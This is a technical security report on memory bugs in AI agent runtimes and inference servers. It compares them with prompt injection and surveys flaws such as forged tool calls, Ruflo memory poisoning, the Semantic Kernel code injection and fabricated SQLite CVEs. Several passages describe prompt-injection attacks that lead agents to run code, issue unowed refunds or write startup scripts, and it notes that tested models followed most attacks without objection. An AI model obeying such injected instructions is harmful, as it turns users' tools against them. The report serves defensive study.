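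A request with ordinary text may be enough to trigger a memory bug in a local server. Averlon's *CVE-2026-43631* describes a use-after-free in llama.cpp's server that depends on timing. If the owner has turned on an option that puts the server to sleep when idle, a request that arrives as the server is going to sleep can make it use the model's vocabulary after freeing it.

### Code that the model writes

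Many agents let the model write a short program when no existing tool fits the task. The program runs in an interpreter, usually a native one such as Codex's V8 or ESP-Claw's Lua. The program shouldn't be able to access memory directly, but a bug in the interpreter can let it, as when a JavaScript function shrank a buffer that Bun was still using.

Models can write code that exploits such bugs. Hacktron's *I let Claude Opus to write me a Chrome exploit* describes a 2026 experiment in which a researcher at the security company asked Anthropic's Claude Opus to attack V8 in the outdated Chromium inside the chat program Discord. The experiment produced a working attack that ran code. It took about a week, 20 hours of human guidance and $2,283, according to VPNCentral's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain*.

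The researcher wanted the exploit, guided the model towards it and ran it against another program, so the experiment doesn't show an agent breaking out of its own interpreter. An attacker might not need the model's skill, though, because they could write the code in advance and use prompt injection to get the agent to run it. No documented case combines these steps, so this danger is also an inference, but it is a good reason to sandbox the interpreter.

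An agent with a general query tool may let an attacker reach flaws in a database such as SQLite, because the model writes the SQL and a stranger's text may influence the model. Most applications don't have this exposure. SQLite's developers tell users that published flaws in the database probably don't affect them, because every past one required an attacker who could run any query or supply a malicious database file, and few applications allow either.

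Coopersmith (2025), in *SQLite*, reports a flaw of this type, CVE-2025-6965. A query could produce an integer too large for its type, which made SQLite read past the end of an array. Version 3.50.2 fixed the flaw in June 2025. SQLite's reassurance is sensible for an ordinary website with fixed queries. A developer who lets a model run any SQL should install such updates promptly and follow the extra precautions in *Defense Against Dark Arts*, SQLite's guide for programs that accept untrusted queries.

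### What changes when a model writes the arguments

In an ordinary program, the flawed path handler would receive paths only from the user or from other code in the program, but in an agent, a stranger with no access to the machine can influence those paths. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested put trusted and untrusted text into the same context. A web page could contain an instruction to save its contents under a very long name full of emoji. If the model follows that instruction, the agent passes the name directly to the handler.

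The model may shorten the name, correct what looks like a typing error or refuse to pass it on. On its blog, the security vendor Penligent relays a report of inputs that worked against a flawed tool server when researchers sent them directly but failed when they went through Claude Desktop. The account is second-hand, but the effect is plausible. It hinders an attacker who needs particular bytes in particular places, such as a memory address, but does little to prevent a crash, which almost any long string can cause. A tool that decodes its argument from a text encoding such as base64 also gives the attacker a way to deliver arbitrary bytes.

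When a tool call fails, a model may repeat it or try small variations, which can cause more crashes. A runtime that saves a tool call before executing it and resumes from the saved conversation after a crash may execute the same call and crash again. The Notion schemas would have had a similar effect because an agent sends its list of tools with every request, so restarting the server wouldn't have helped until someone removed the tools or installed the fix. Repeated attempts also help an attacker who has to guess an address, as with vLLM's video flaw.

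### CoreBreak: tool calls without a model

In August 2026 two security researchers, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, showed at the Black Hat conference that some runtimes would execute tool calls that no model had written. They call the pattern CoreBreak. As The Hacker News (2026) explains, the runtimes received data in the form of a tool call and executed it without checking where it had come from. The details varied:

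| Product | What an attacker needed | The fix |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | Permission to send requests to the agent | Rejects tool calls that the caller supplies |
| Google's Agent Development Kit | A way to add events to the agent's session | Compares each approval with the original call, and rejects calls in users' messages |
| Vercel's packages for running Codex and OpenCode | Code already running in the agent's sandbox | Requires a one-time authorization tied to a call the model made |

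In Amazon's case, a user could put a tool call in the last message of a request, and the runtime would execute it without calling the model. The researchers say a similar shortcut exists in Strands, the open-source library that AgentCore builds on. It was still there on 5 August, after the project had closed a proposal to remove it. In its documentation, Amazon tells developers to build the message history themselves rather than accept it from callers. A Strands application is therefore exposed only if it lets outsiders write to that history.

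Google's most serious flaw, with a score of 9.3, let someone who could add events to the session forge the human approval that some tools require. The forgery worked because the runtime didn't check that the approval matched the tool and arguments in the original request.

These were failures of authorization and input validation, and none of them corrupted memory. They matter for memory bugs because a forged call doesn't pass through the model, so the model can't refuse it or change its bytes, and constrained decoding never runs. If the agent with the path tool enforced the 200-character limit only through constrained decoding, a forged path could be 10,000 bytes long. A length check in the handler would reject it.

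Handlers should treat every argument as untrusted, even when the call appears to come from the agent's own model. Pirch and colleagues compare tools to system calls, the requests that programs make to an operating system's kernel. The kernel has to check the addresses and lengths in those requests, no matter which program sends them.

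## What does a memory bug give an attacker that prompt injection does not?

An attacker who can make an agent run shell commands seems to have little use for a memory bug. Those commands can already read files, install programs and contact other machines. The prompt injection may take only a paragraph of English on a web page, whereas Claude Opus took about a week to write the V8 exploit. Users can't count on the model to refuse. Pirch and colleagues report that the models they tested carried out most of the researchers' attacks without objection.

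OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, part of the agent's documentation, supports this view. It describes most failures as cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". By default, OpenClaw runs shell commands on the user's machine without asking for approval. The project doesn't treat a prompt injection as a vulnerability unless it also bypasses a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. It also tells users to treat anyone who can edit the agent's configuration files as a trusted operator, and a shell running as the user can normally edit those files.

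The argument is largely right for an agent like this, but much weaker for one without a shell. An injected instruction can only reach what the model's tools can reach, while a memory bug may expose anything in the process.

### What a runtime's process holds

A typical runtime's process contains:

- the key for the model service, and tokens or passwords for email, databases and anything else the tools use
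- the system prompt, the current conversation and the results of recent tool calls
- other users' sessions, if the same process serves several people
- open connections to messaging apps, databases and tool servers, many of them already logged in

The model receives only the text that the runtime puts in its prompt. If an access key never appears there, prompt injection can expose it only if the model has a tool that can read it, such as a shell. But the runtime usually has to hold the key in memory to use it, so an out-of-bounds read in any native library in that process could leak it. Programs also rarely erase memory when they release it, so a leak may include parts of conversations that have already ended.

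An attacker who steals a key can usually use it from their own machine until someone revokes it. An open connection is harder to steal, but an attacker who controls the process can use it from inside that process. For example, they can send queries over a database connection the runtime has already authenticated, without learning the password.

### Four deployments compared

| Deployment | Prompt injection alone | A memory read adds | A memory write adds | Control of the process adds |
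|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal agent with a shell | Nearly everything the user can reach | Secrets that exist only in memory | Little beyond a crash | A way in that doesn't need the model |
| Agent with a few narrow tools | Misuse of those tools, and leaks from the prompt | Keys for the services behind the tools | Changed limits or approvals | Anything those keys and the network allow |
| Inference server shared by many users | A changed answer to the request that contains it | Other users' prompts and keys | Altered answers, or an outage for everyone | The models, and every user's requests and answers |
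| Code interpreter in a sandbox | Any program the sandbox permits | Little, unless the interpreter shares the runtime's process | The same | The same |

On a personal agent, a prompt injection may reach even other people's conversations. OpenClaw's default settings, for example, let an unsandboxed agent read every session on the same gateway. A memory bug still gives the attacker one advantage, because it may work before the agent has checked who is messaging it. OpenClaw's main defence is a list of people who may message the agent, but a flaw in the code that parses a message before that check could let in a stranger who isn't on the list. vLLM's video flaw could let an attacker past the server's key check in the same way.

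The difference is largest for an agent with narrow tools. Suppose a shop's customer-service agent can look up an order and refund up to $50, and customers can send it photos of damaged goods. The refund tool might look like this:

```python
def refund(order, amount):
    if amount > 50:
        return "A manager has to approve this."
    payments.send(order.customer, amount)    # uses the shop's payment key
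```

A customer could hide an instruction in a message and get the model to approve a refund that the shop doesn't owe. If nothing limits the number of refunds, the model may do this many times, so narrow tools don't make injection harmless. But each call goes through `refund`, and the attacker can't get more than $50 at a time.

Now suppose one of the photos triggers a memory bug in the native image decoder. The process running the decoder has to hold the credentials for the model's two tools, even if the tools themselves look harmless. If the bug leaks the payment key, the attacker can contact the payment service directly and request any amount the key permits. If it gives them control of the process, they can also use the order database and any internal systems the server can reach.

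An inference server usually runs no tools of its own. A malicious prompt changes the answer to one request, and the agent that sent the request may act on that answer, but other users' requests are separate. A bug that lets an attacker read the server's memory can expose data from those requests too. According to GCVE, the data leaked through Bleeding Llama could include other users' conversations.

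*Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by the security company Wiz, describes a chain of flaws in Triton, a program for serving models to many users. Part of Triton is written in C++ and exchanges data with a separate Python process through a shared region of memory with a secret name. Wiz found that a very large request could produce an error message containing that name.

Triton also lets clients use shared memory for their inputs and outputs, which avoids copying large amounts of data. It didn't check whether the region a client named belonged to that client, so an attacker could supply the leaked name, then read and write Triton's private data through ordinary requests. This required no buffer overflow, but some of the data contained pointers, and changing them could cause reads and writes outside the region. Wiz withheld the details of how to get from there to running code. NVIDIA released a fix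 in August 2025.

Triton also had an ordinary memory bug, an out-of-bounds write in the code that handles messages between its processes (Zero Day Initiative, *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution*, 2025). By combining it with other flaws, an attacker without a password could run code as root, the most powerful account on a Linux system.

Wiz lists stolen models, intercepted data and altered answers among the possible results of its chain. For agents, altered answers may be the worst. An agent executes the tool calls in the model's response, so an attacker who controls the server could write tool calls for every agent that uses it. If some of those are personal agents with shells, one memory bug on the server could let the attacker run commands on all of their machines. This follows from how the agent loop works, though Wiz doesn't describe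 an attack on agents.

The value of a memory bug in a code interpreter depends on what surrounds the interpreter. Prompt injection may already let the attacker run any program inside the sandbox. If the interpreter is Python in its own container, a memory bug in it adds almost nothing, because a Python script can normally use ctypes to access raw memory in its own process. To gain more, the attacker would need a flaw in the sandbox or in the code that reads the program's output back into the runtime.

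If the interpreter is a library inside the runtime's process, the language's restrictions may be the only thing keeping a script away from the runtime's secrets. ESP-Claw's Lua interpreter is in this position because ordinary ESP32 firmware has no separate processes. A memory bug in the interpreter could let a restricted script take control of the whole device.

### Checks inside and outside the process

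The shop's $50 limit works against prompt injection because the model can only request a refund through the function that checks it. An attacker who controls the process can skip the function and call the payment service directly. Approval prompts and lists of permitted commands fail for the same reason if the runtime enforces them itself. Even without full control, an attacker might succeed with an out-of-bounds write that changes a stored approval.

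Logs have the same weakness. Pirch and colleagues report that most agents keep theirs in a simple JSON file that a malicious skill or tool can overwrite, and they recommend storage that only accepts additions or reveals tampering. Copies sent to another machine should preserve the record of events before the takeover, but the attacker controls what the process reports afterward.

This weakness is common in current agents because their parts usually all run with the same privileges. NVIDIA criticizes long-running agents whose "guardrails" run in the same process they are supposed to guard. Its OpenShell software runs an agent inside a sandbox and enforces rules from outside it on the agent's use of files, the network and programs. Claude Code and Codex can run in OpenShell unmodified.

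OpenShell runs the agent as an unprivileged user, and the kernel blocks system calls that the agent shouldn't make. Even if a memory bug gives an attacker control of the agent, their code still has to go through the kernel to open a file or a network connection. NVIDIA also describes a way to keep the model service's key out of the agent. The agent sends its request to a local router, which removes any credentials the agent supplied and adds the real ones.

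Both hiding the real key and removing the agent's credentials matter. If the agent's credentials weren't removed, an attacker could send stolen data to their own account at the same model provider, and a rule that allows traffic to that provider wouldn't block it.

The sandbox and the kernel, which is mostly written in C, can have flaws of their own, so NVIDIA's claim that even a fully compromised agent can't override these rules is too strong as a general promise. Attackers can also exploit the connections around a sandbox. SC Media's *Nvidia NemoClaw vulnerability allows full control of AI agent’s local model server* reports a flaw in NemoClaw, NVIDIA's package for running OpenClaw inside OpenShell. When NemoClaw used a local Ollama server, a malicious website could take control of that server through the user's browser and add hidden instructions to every message the agent sent to the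 model. The attacker didn't need to corrupt memory or break out of the sandbox.

External checks also can't distinguish legitimate use of a permission from malicious use. An attacker who controls the agent can't copy a key that stays in the router, but can keep making requests through the router at the owner's expense. In the shop, the payment service could itself enforce the $50 limit and a daily total. The attacker could still issue false refunds, but only up to that total.

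Approval prompts need similar care. If the compromised process writes the text the user sees, it can ask for permission to read a calendar and then use the approval to send a file. The program that asks for approval has to run outside that process and show the user the same request it will carry out.

### Two takeovers without memory corruption

In 2026, researchers used flaws in two popular products to show what an attacker can gain by controlling an agent's runtime. Neither case involved a memory bug, but an attacker who took control through a memory bug could gain much the same things.

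LangGraph, an agent framework from the makers of LangChain, uses checkpoints to save an agent's state between steps. *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026) describes how two flaws in the code that reads checkpoints could let an attacker run commands on the server.

One flaw was an SQL injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a database command. LangGraph let a program search checkpoints by field and value. It handled the values safely but inserted the field names directly into the query. An attacker could use a field name to add a fake checkpoint to the search results without storing anything in the database.

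The other flaw was unsafe deserialization. A checkpoint could contain the name of a Python function, which LangGraph would call when it unpacked the checkpoint. LangGraph had pickle turned off by default and parsed the data with a library written in Rust, but neither precaution helped because LangGraph's own Python code looked up the function and called it.

The attack worked only if a developer hosted LangGraph themselves, stored checkpoints in SQLite, and let users control the search filter. LangGraph has around 50 million downloads a month, but that figure doesn't show how many applications met all these conditions. LangChain stopped the attack in December 2025 by fixing the SQL injection, then fixed the deserialization flaw in March 2026. It also fixed a similar injection in the version for Redis, another database.

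According to Check Point, the security company that did the research, an attacker would gain the agent's keys, its full conversation history, customer records from connected systems, and a route into the internal network. The company calls this "categorically different" from a prompt injection that affects one session. That is fair for a customer-service agent with narrow tools, but less so for an OpenClaw gateway with default settings, where one injected session may be able to read the others.

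The other product, Ruflo, coordinates groups of coding agents. Its flaw, CVE-2026-59726, was mainly that it required no password. Ruflo's tools sit behind a bridge for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The Hacker News' *Ruflo MCP Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands and Poison AI Memory* (2026) reports that the bridge exposed 233 tools, including one that ran shell commands, and by default accepted requests from any network that could reach it. A single request could run a command. The flaw scored 10 out of 10 for severity, and NIST's *CVE-2026-59726 Detail* (2026) lists missing authentication and command injection among its causes.

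The commands ran in a container as an ordinary user, but this protected very little. SecurityWeek's *Critical Ruflo Flaw Lets Attackers Spawn Rogue AI Swarms* reports that an attacker could read the model providers' keys, steal conversations or start new agents at the owner's expense without further privileges. The attacker did not need to escape the container because the keys were inside it.

An attacker could also write false lessons into AgentDB, the store from which Ruflo's agents learn, and influence answers to every user. Noma Security's *Noma Labs Discovers Critical Vulnerability in Widely Adopted Open Source AI Agent* (2026) warns that these lessons could keep affecting answers long after the attacker had gone. Prompt injection can also poison an agent's notes, but only through what the agent itself writes down. An attacker who controls the runtime can write to the store directly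 and bypass any sanitization the runtime normally does.

SC Media's *Maximum severity vulnerability in Ruflo AI platform allows memory tampering* calls the altered notes "persistent memory corruption", but altering them is memory poisoning, not a memory bug.

Ruflo's maintainer released a fix within 24 hours of Noma's report on 30 June 2026. Version 3.16.3 accepts only local connections by default and puts the shell tool behind an extra control. Installing it fixes the vulnerability but doesn't remove any false lessons an attacker has already stored.

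### Recovering from a takeover

Synack's *RufRoot Exposed the Hidden AI Agent Attack Surface* gives the usual response to an attacker running code on a server: isolate the server, install the patch, replace the credentials, investigate and rebuild. Isolation has to come first because an attacker who still controls the process can read each new credential as soon as the owner installs it.

The owner should replace every credential the process held or could reach, including the model key, database passwords and tokens for connected services. Check Point recommends avoiding long-lived keys where possible, which limits how long a stolen key is useful. New keys don't undo the theft of conversations or customer records, so the owner may also have to warn the people affected.

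If a flaw only leaks memory, as Bleeding Llama does, replacing the leaked credentials may be enough, provided nobody has used them to get in elsewhere. Once an attacker has run code, Noma recommends rebuilding the containers from a clean image, which removes any programs the attacker left in them.

Rebuilding a container usually leaves its database in place, because administrators normally keep data outside the container so that it survives updates. The owner therefore has to check the stored state separately, which for Ruflo means looking for planted entries in AgentDB and signs of tampering in MongoDB, which holds its conversations. A false lesson may look much like a real one, so it helps if the runtime has recorded where each entry came from. If the attacker could have changed those records too, restoring a backup from before the intrusion is safer than picking out the bad entries.

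To choose that backup, the owner needs to know when the intrusion began, and the server's logs may not be reliable. SecurityWeek notes that in Ruflo's case, an attacker could clear the shell history. Firewall logs and the model provider's usage records are better evidence, since the attacker can't edit them from inside the agent's process.

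## How common are memory bugs among the flaws found in agent frameworks?

Memory bugs are rare among the published flaws in agents and orchestration frameworks, most of which come from missing permission checks, injected commands and careless file handling. Memory bugs are more common in inference engines, and they make up most of the known records for llama.cpp. This pattern fits the languages these programs are written in, but the counts are rough, and some published records describe bugs that don't exist.

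### Twenty-three flaws in OpenClaw and its relatives

360 Vulnerability Research Institute's *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis* (May 2026) covers OpenClaw and ten related products. Some of the ten contain OpenClaw, and others are new programs built on the same ideas. The institute searched for flaws with its own AI agent, which mapped each product's entry points, traced data between source files, and compared bundled components with a database of known vulnerabilities.

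The institute confirmed 23 flaws and reported them to the developers. Grouped by the type it gave each one, they are:

| Type of flaw | Number |
|---|---|
| Bypass of authentication, authorization or access control | 8 |
| Remote command execution | 4 |
| Information disclosure | 3 |
| Reading or writing files outside the permitted folder | 3 |
| Server-side request forgery (making the agent contact an internal address) | 2 |
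| Denial of service | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 1 |
| Logic flaw | 1 |

Two of the flaws are critical, ten are high and eleven are medium. None is listed as memory corruption.

Some of these labels describe an effect without giving its cause. A memory bug can lead to remote command execution or denial of service, so the table alone doesn't rule one out. But the cases that the institute explains in detail all have other causes. In OpenClaw, for example, the runtime checked that the user had approved a script but not that the script was still the same, so an attacker could replace its contents after the approval.

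In another case, an assistant written in Rust protected its login with a six-digit pairing code and blocked any client that guessed too often. But it identified clients by a request header that the client writes, so an attacker could change the header to appear as a new client each time and try all million codes.

The study covers OpenClaw (TypeScript), Nanobot (Python), PicoClaw (Go) and ZeroClaw (Rust), so it is good evidence about mainstream personal agents. It leaves out NullClaw, MimiClaw and zclaw, the few agents written in Zig and C, and so provides no evidence about the agents whose own code is most likely to contain memory bugs.

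### OpenClaw's advisories

An advisory is a notice that a project publishes about a flaw in its software. It doesn't need a CVE number, so OpenClaw has many more advisories than CVE records. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 advisories between 31 January and 15 April 2026. 360 Vulnerability Research Institute reported more than 535 by 11 May, and Zhang and colleagues downloaded 602 dated up to 15 May.

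The last two totals imply 67 new advisories in four days, but the institute puts the usual rate at a little over four a day. The two groups may have counted differently.

Zhang and colleagues sorted 446 of the 602 advisories by CWE number, using the labels that OpenClaw's maintainers and GitHub's reviewers had assigned. The largest classes were authorization bypass (77), path traversal (31), where a crafted file name leads outside the permitted folder, and command injection (30). None of the 25 classes they list with at least five advisories each is a memory class.

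That sets a limit on how many memory bugs the collection can contain:

```
advisories sorted                   446
in the 25 larger classes            368
in classes of four or fewer          78    =  17%
```

Memory bugs account for at most 17% of the advisories, and that would require every small class to be a memory class. The true figure is probably far lower, because the 78 advisories in the small classes are spread over dozens of classes.

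The count could be missing some memory bugs because the researchers excluded 26 advisories whose fixes changed no JavaScript or TypeScript, only files such as documentation, configuration or lockfiles. A lockfile records the exact version of each library that a program uses. If OpenClaw's developers fixed a memory bug by moving to a newer version of a native library, the fix might change only the lockfile, and the researchers would have excluded the advisory.

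Of the 470 OpenClaw advisories in the earlier analysis, 121 concern the gateway's network interface, 119 concern connections to messaging channels, and 77 concern the component that decides which shell commands the agent may run. Many of those 77 stem from the mistaken assumption that a program can tell what a command will do by examining its text.

### Running code without corrupting memory

The most serious flaws in agent frameworks let an attacker run code, which is also the worst result of a memory bug. *When prompts become shells* (Microsoft, 2026) describes two such flaws in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents. Microsoft demonstrated the first with a single prompt that started a program on the computer running the agent, and notes that this required no memory corruption bug.

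That flaw, CVE-2026-26030, was in a search tool. Microsoft's example is an agent that finds hotels. The model supplies the name of a city, and the framework builds a small piece of Python code to filter the results, roughly like this:

```python
code = "lambda x: x.city == '" + city + "'"

# Paris      lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'
# L'Aquila   lambda x: x.city == 'L'Aquila'    the quotation ends after L
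```

If the city is L'Aquila, the apostrophe ends the quoted string early, and Python tries to parse the rest of the name as code, which only causes an error. But an attacker who can influence the city name through prompt injection can supply valid Python, and the framework will run it.

Semantic Kernel's developers had foreseen this, so the framework searched the finished code for a list of forbidden names and ran it without Python's built-in functions. But the list was incomplete, and Python has other ways to reach the same functions. Version 1.39.4 instead permits only a short list of operations that filters need, such as comparisons. The flaw exposed only agents that used the Python package's in-memory store with its default search filter.

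The second flaw, CVE-2026-25592, was in the .NET version of Semantic Kernel, which can run model-written code in a sandbox in Microsoft's cloud. A helper function copies the results back to the agent's own machine. A developer had accidentally marked this function as a tool, so the model could call it and choose where to save the file. An attacker could use an injected prompt to make the agent write a malicious script in the sandbox and save it to the Windows startup folder, where it would run the next time someone signed in.

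The sandbox worked as intended in this attack. Version 1.71.0 fixed the flaw by removing the mark, so the model could no longer call the function, and by adding a check on the destination that applies when developers call it themselves.

A later post in Microsoft's series (2026) describes a flaw in AutoGen Studio, a tool for building agents, that let a web page opened by an agent reach a privileged control channel on the same machine. The developers fixed it before the affected code reached the public Python package. Neither this flaw nor LangGraph's code-execution flaws, an SQL injection and an unsafe deserialization, involved a memory bug.

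Larger collections show the same pattern. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) ranks the weakness types in GitHub's advisories for packages that work with language models. Code injection is the most common with 24 occurrences, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization with 22 each. No memory class is in the top ten. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) finds that four injection and code-execution classes make up 65.9% of the flaws where the model is part of the path to the harm.

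### Counts for two inference engines

Inference engines have a different mix. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* had 56 entries on 23 October 2026. It gives no CWE numbers, so the only way to sort the entries is by their titles and summaries. An entry counts as a memory bug here if it describes an invalid access, an integer overflow or the use of uninitialized memory, which is memory that may still hold old data:

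| Main problem | Entries |
|---|---|
| A crash or exhausted resources, without memory misuse | 28 |
| Unsafe deserialization or loading of untrusted code | 7 |
| Memory bug | 6 |
| Server-side request forgery | 4 |
| Other, such as missing authentication or leaked information | 11 |

Memory bugs are therefore about 11% of the list. That figure excludes two borderline entries, one about leaked memory addresses and one about an invalid index of −1 that a check on the graphics chip caught. Counting both would raise the share to 14%. However, two of the six entries counted concern the same flaw. One describes the sparse tensor with a false index, and the other describes a later gap in the fix.

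The list includes two memory bugs in vLLM's GPU code. In one, an integer overflow could copy part of one user's answer into another user's. In the other, a truncated integer left part of a buffer unfilled, so the buffer could still contain data from someone else's request. Neither bug gives an attacker control of the server, but both can expose private data when users share a server.

llama.cpp is harder to count because databases file its records under several names. Radical Notion's *ggml-org llama.cpp Vulnerabilities* had 13 records in June 2026, while Radical Notion's *ggml Vulnerabilities* has 16 under a slightly different vendor name. *llama.cpp — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories* has only five, all from February 2024. Someone who looked up one name and stopped there would miss much of the project's history.

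In an incomplete set of 22 llama.cpp records from 2024 to 2026, 20 describe memory bugs. Sixteen of these are out-of-bounds accesses or the integer overflows that cause them, two involve null pointers, one is a use-after-free, and one is an uninitialized variable. Of the other two records, one describes unlimited recursion, and OSV's *CVE-2026-52131* (2026) describes a failed internal check that stops the program.

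| Software | Main languages | Records sorted | Memory bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | TypeScript | 446 advisories, to 15 May 2026 | No class with more than 4 |
| vLLM | Python over C++ and CUDA | 56 entries, to 23 October 2026 | 6 |
| llama.cpp | C++, C | 22 CVE records, incomplete | 20 |

The differences between the three rows are large enough to trust their order, but not the exact percentages. The rows use different databases, dates and rules, and OpenClaw is a finished agent, not a framework. A sound count would apply one rule to at least two frameworks and two engines, which isn't possible with these lists. Relying on official labels wouldn't solve the problem either, since NVD's label for vLLM's video flaw leaves out the buffer overflow.

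### Why published flaws are a biased sample

The programming language explains most of the difference. OpenClaw's own code is TypeScript, so it would have few memory bugs even if its developers were careless. When a researcher finds a flaw in the native code beneath it, the vulnerability record usually names the library, as the first record for FFmpeg's JPEG2000 overflow did. An agent with an outdated browser or database may therefore be vulnerable to dozens of memory bugs even if its own advisories list none.

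Researchers' methods also affect the results. Zhang and colleagues built their scanner for JavaScript and TypeScript and based its rules on OpenClaw's earlier advisories. In *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) start from a known flaw and search for similar ones in other projects. This works well because developers of AI software repeat the same mistakes. The paper notes more than 17 SQL injections of one kind in the framework LlamaIndex alone.

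A search that starts from known flaws mostly finds more flaws of the same types. The 251 public vulnerabilities that Dong and colleagues collected come from only 18 projects. The patterns they found most often across projects were resource exhaustion (16), access-control bypasses (13), server-side request forgery (11) and unsafe deserialization of models (9). If nobody has tested a framework's native dependencies with malformed input, the search has no recorded memory bugs to start from.

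Each project also decides which flaws get an advisory. OpenClaw doesn't count a prompt injection alone as a vulnerability, so its totals leave out one very common problem. In January 2026, a llama.cpp developer narrowed what the project considers a vulnerability, and another developer approved the change the same day (ngxson, 2026, *security*).

llama.cpp's *SECURITY.md* excludes every topic covered by its advice on safe use. A later copy of llama.cpp's *SECURITY.md* tells users not to expose the project's server, or its feature for sharing work between machines, to an untrusted network. The developers can reasonably say that they never meant these parts for hostile traffic. But many people run the server for others anyway, and a policy like this could leave a real memory bug without an advisory.

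Such bugs can still get a CVE record. CVELogic lists CVE-2026-34159, a bug in llama.cpp's feature for sharing work between machines. If a message described a tensor with a certain field set to zero, llama.cpp skipped all its bounds checks, which let an attacker without a password read and write the program's memory.

A long list of advisories can also be a sign of care, because a project that investigates every report and publishes the results looks worse in a count than one that fixes bugs without publishing them. OpenClaw has attracted an unusually large number of researchers, which accounts for some of its 602 advisories.

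### A buffer overflow in LLM-Claw

GCVE's *CVE-2025-12345* (2026) describes a buffer overflow in a product called LLM-Claw. It appears to be a memory bug in an agent library's own code, a kind of flaw missing from these counts. The record's number looks like a placeholder, but the record is published and dated 3 March 2026.

The flaw is supposedly in a function called `agent_deploy_init`, in the file `/agents/deploy/initiate.c`. The `.c` extension suggests that LLM-Claw is written at least partly in C. The record lists four affected versions, from 0.1.0 to 0.1.1a-p1. According to the record, someone with basic access could carry out the attack over the network. The severity score is 8.8.

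The record leaves out almost everything needed to check this:

- It gives the vendor as "n/a".
- It has no link to the source code or to a website for the product.
- It advises users to apply a patch but doesn't link one or name a fixed version.
- It doesn't explain which input overflows which buffer.

Both references in the entry lead to VulDB, a commercial vulnerability database that also assigned the entry's number and is the only party credited. The entry therefore contains no independent evidence that the flaw, or even the product, exists.

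The record's ratings are also inconsistent. One version of the severity score is based on mature attack code being available, another is based on only a demonstration, and CISA's assessment lists no exploitation. The first version is also based on an official fix and a confirmed report, though the record links to neither. CISA's assessment and NVD's copy don't fill these gaps. By April 2026, NVD had marked the record as deferred, meaning its analysts had put off examining it.

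LLM-Claw may be a real but obscure project with a real bug, since small projects disappear and some legitimate records are this thin. But until someone produces the code, the flaw is unverified and shouldn't count as an example of a memory bug in an agent framework.

### Fifty-four invented vulnerabilities

A CVE number doesn't show that anyone has reproduced a bug. In late July 2026, a new GitHub account published 55 advisories, many of them about SQLite. Berger (2026) reports in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* that researchers at the security company JFrog found that 54 were fabricated. The remaining advisory described a real bug but had unverified details.

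JFrog closely examined six of the SQLite records, all for alleged use-after-free bugs with severity scores from 7.5 to 9.8. The researchers compared each allegation with the source code of the version listed in the record, then built that version with a sanitizer and ran the advisory's attack. None of the attacks triggered a memory error, and several failed immediately because they weren't valid SQL or JSON.

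The source code provided even clearer evidence. The advisory for CVE-2026-51302 placed the flaw in a function that SQLite's developers added two years after the version in question. Another advisory cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that had only 2,706 lines. A third listed a fixed release in which the relevant file hadn't changed. JFrog also ran the advisories through a detector that classified them as AI-generated, but such detectors make mistakes, and the missing code is much stronger evidence.

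The false records nevertheless reached official databases. NVD showed some of them as critical, and Red Hat briefly gave CVE-2026-51302 the maximum score of 10 before lowering it to 7.6. Hipp, who created SQLite, learned of the records from outside analysts. In *Fake CVEs against SQLite*, Hipp (2026) complains that MITRE accepts a record from anyone without validation but requires validation before removing one.

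According to The Next Web's *Someone posted 55 vulnerabilities in days. 54 were AI-invented*, NVD analysts stopped manually checking records in depth in early 2024 because too many reports were arriving, and by the end of 2025 they had a backlog of more than 27,000. Inventing an advisory now takes almost no effort, but checking one requires reading the code, building the program and running the test.

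By 31 July, *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed the hoax reports as rejected. But anyone who had counted SQLite's flaws by weakness type that week would have included a batch of nonexistent use-after-free bugs, and a coding agent assigned to fix them might have changed working code. Some databases filter reports more than others. GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* states that people still validate every advisory marked as reviewed, though this now takes longer.

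Berger lists four warning signs: no confirmation from the vendor, no link to a code change, contradictory or empty product details, and references to code that doesn't exist. Nothing connects the LLM-Claw record to the GitHub account, and VulDB published the record almost five months earlier. The record shows the first three signs, which raise doubt but don't prove it was invented. Checking for the fourth would settle the question, but that requires the source code of one of the versions the record names.

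## Does a memory-safe language solve the problem?

A memory-safe language prevents most memory bugs in code written in it. It doesn't fix bugs in the C libraries that the code calls, and it doesn't prevent authorization mistakes. Bun, the JavaScript runtime under Claude Code, is a good test because its developers moved more than half a million lines from Zig to Rust in May 2026 but kept the underlying C and C++ libraries.

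### Callbacks that free memory still in use

To explain the move, Sumner lists thirteen bugs that the team fixed in version 1.3.14, the last release in Zig. Five are memory leaks. Most of the others are invalid accesses, and one is a double free in the code that reads web page styles.

Five of the thirteen come from re-entrant callbacks. Native code calls a JavaScript function in the middle of a job, and that function changes the data the job is using. The two buffer functions that kept using an old size had this problem. So did Bun's HTTP/2 code, which keeps a connection's streams (its separate requests) in a hash table. Simplified, the faulty code did this:

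```zig
const stream = streams.getPtr(id).?;  // an address inside the table
callListener(id);                     // runs the user's JavaScript
stream.closed = true;                 // the table may have moved
```

If the listener starts a new request, Bun adds a stream to the table. If the table is full, Bun allocates a larger block of memory, moves the streams there and frees the old block. The last line then writes to freed memory. This bug can stay hidden for years because the code works whenever the listener starts no request or the table has room.

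A similar bug in the code for sending several UDP messages at once caused an out-of-bounds write. One of the compression bugs involved a second thread instead of a callback, because a program could reset a stream while a background thread was still writing to it.

Anthropic's developers write the JavaScript in Claude Code, so an attacker would need to find an input that makes their code behave in one of these ways. The bugs are more dangerous in an agent that uses Bun to run scripts written by a model.

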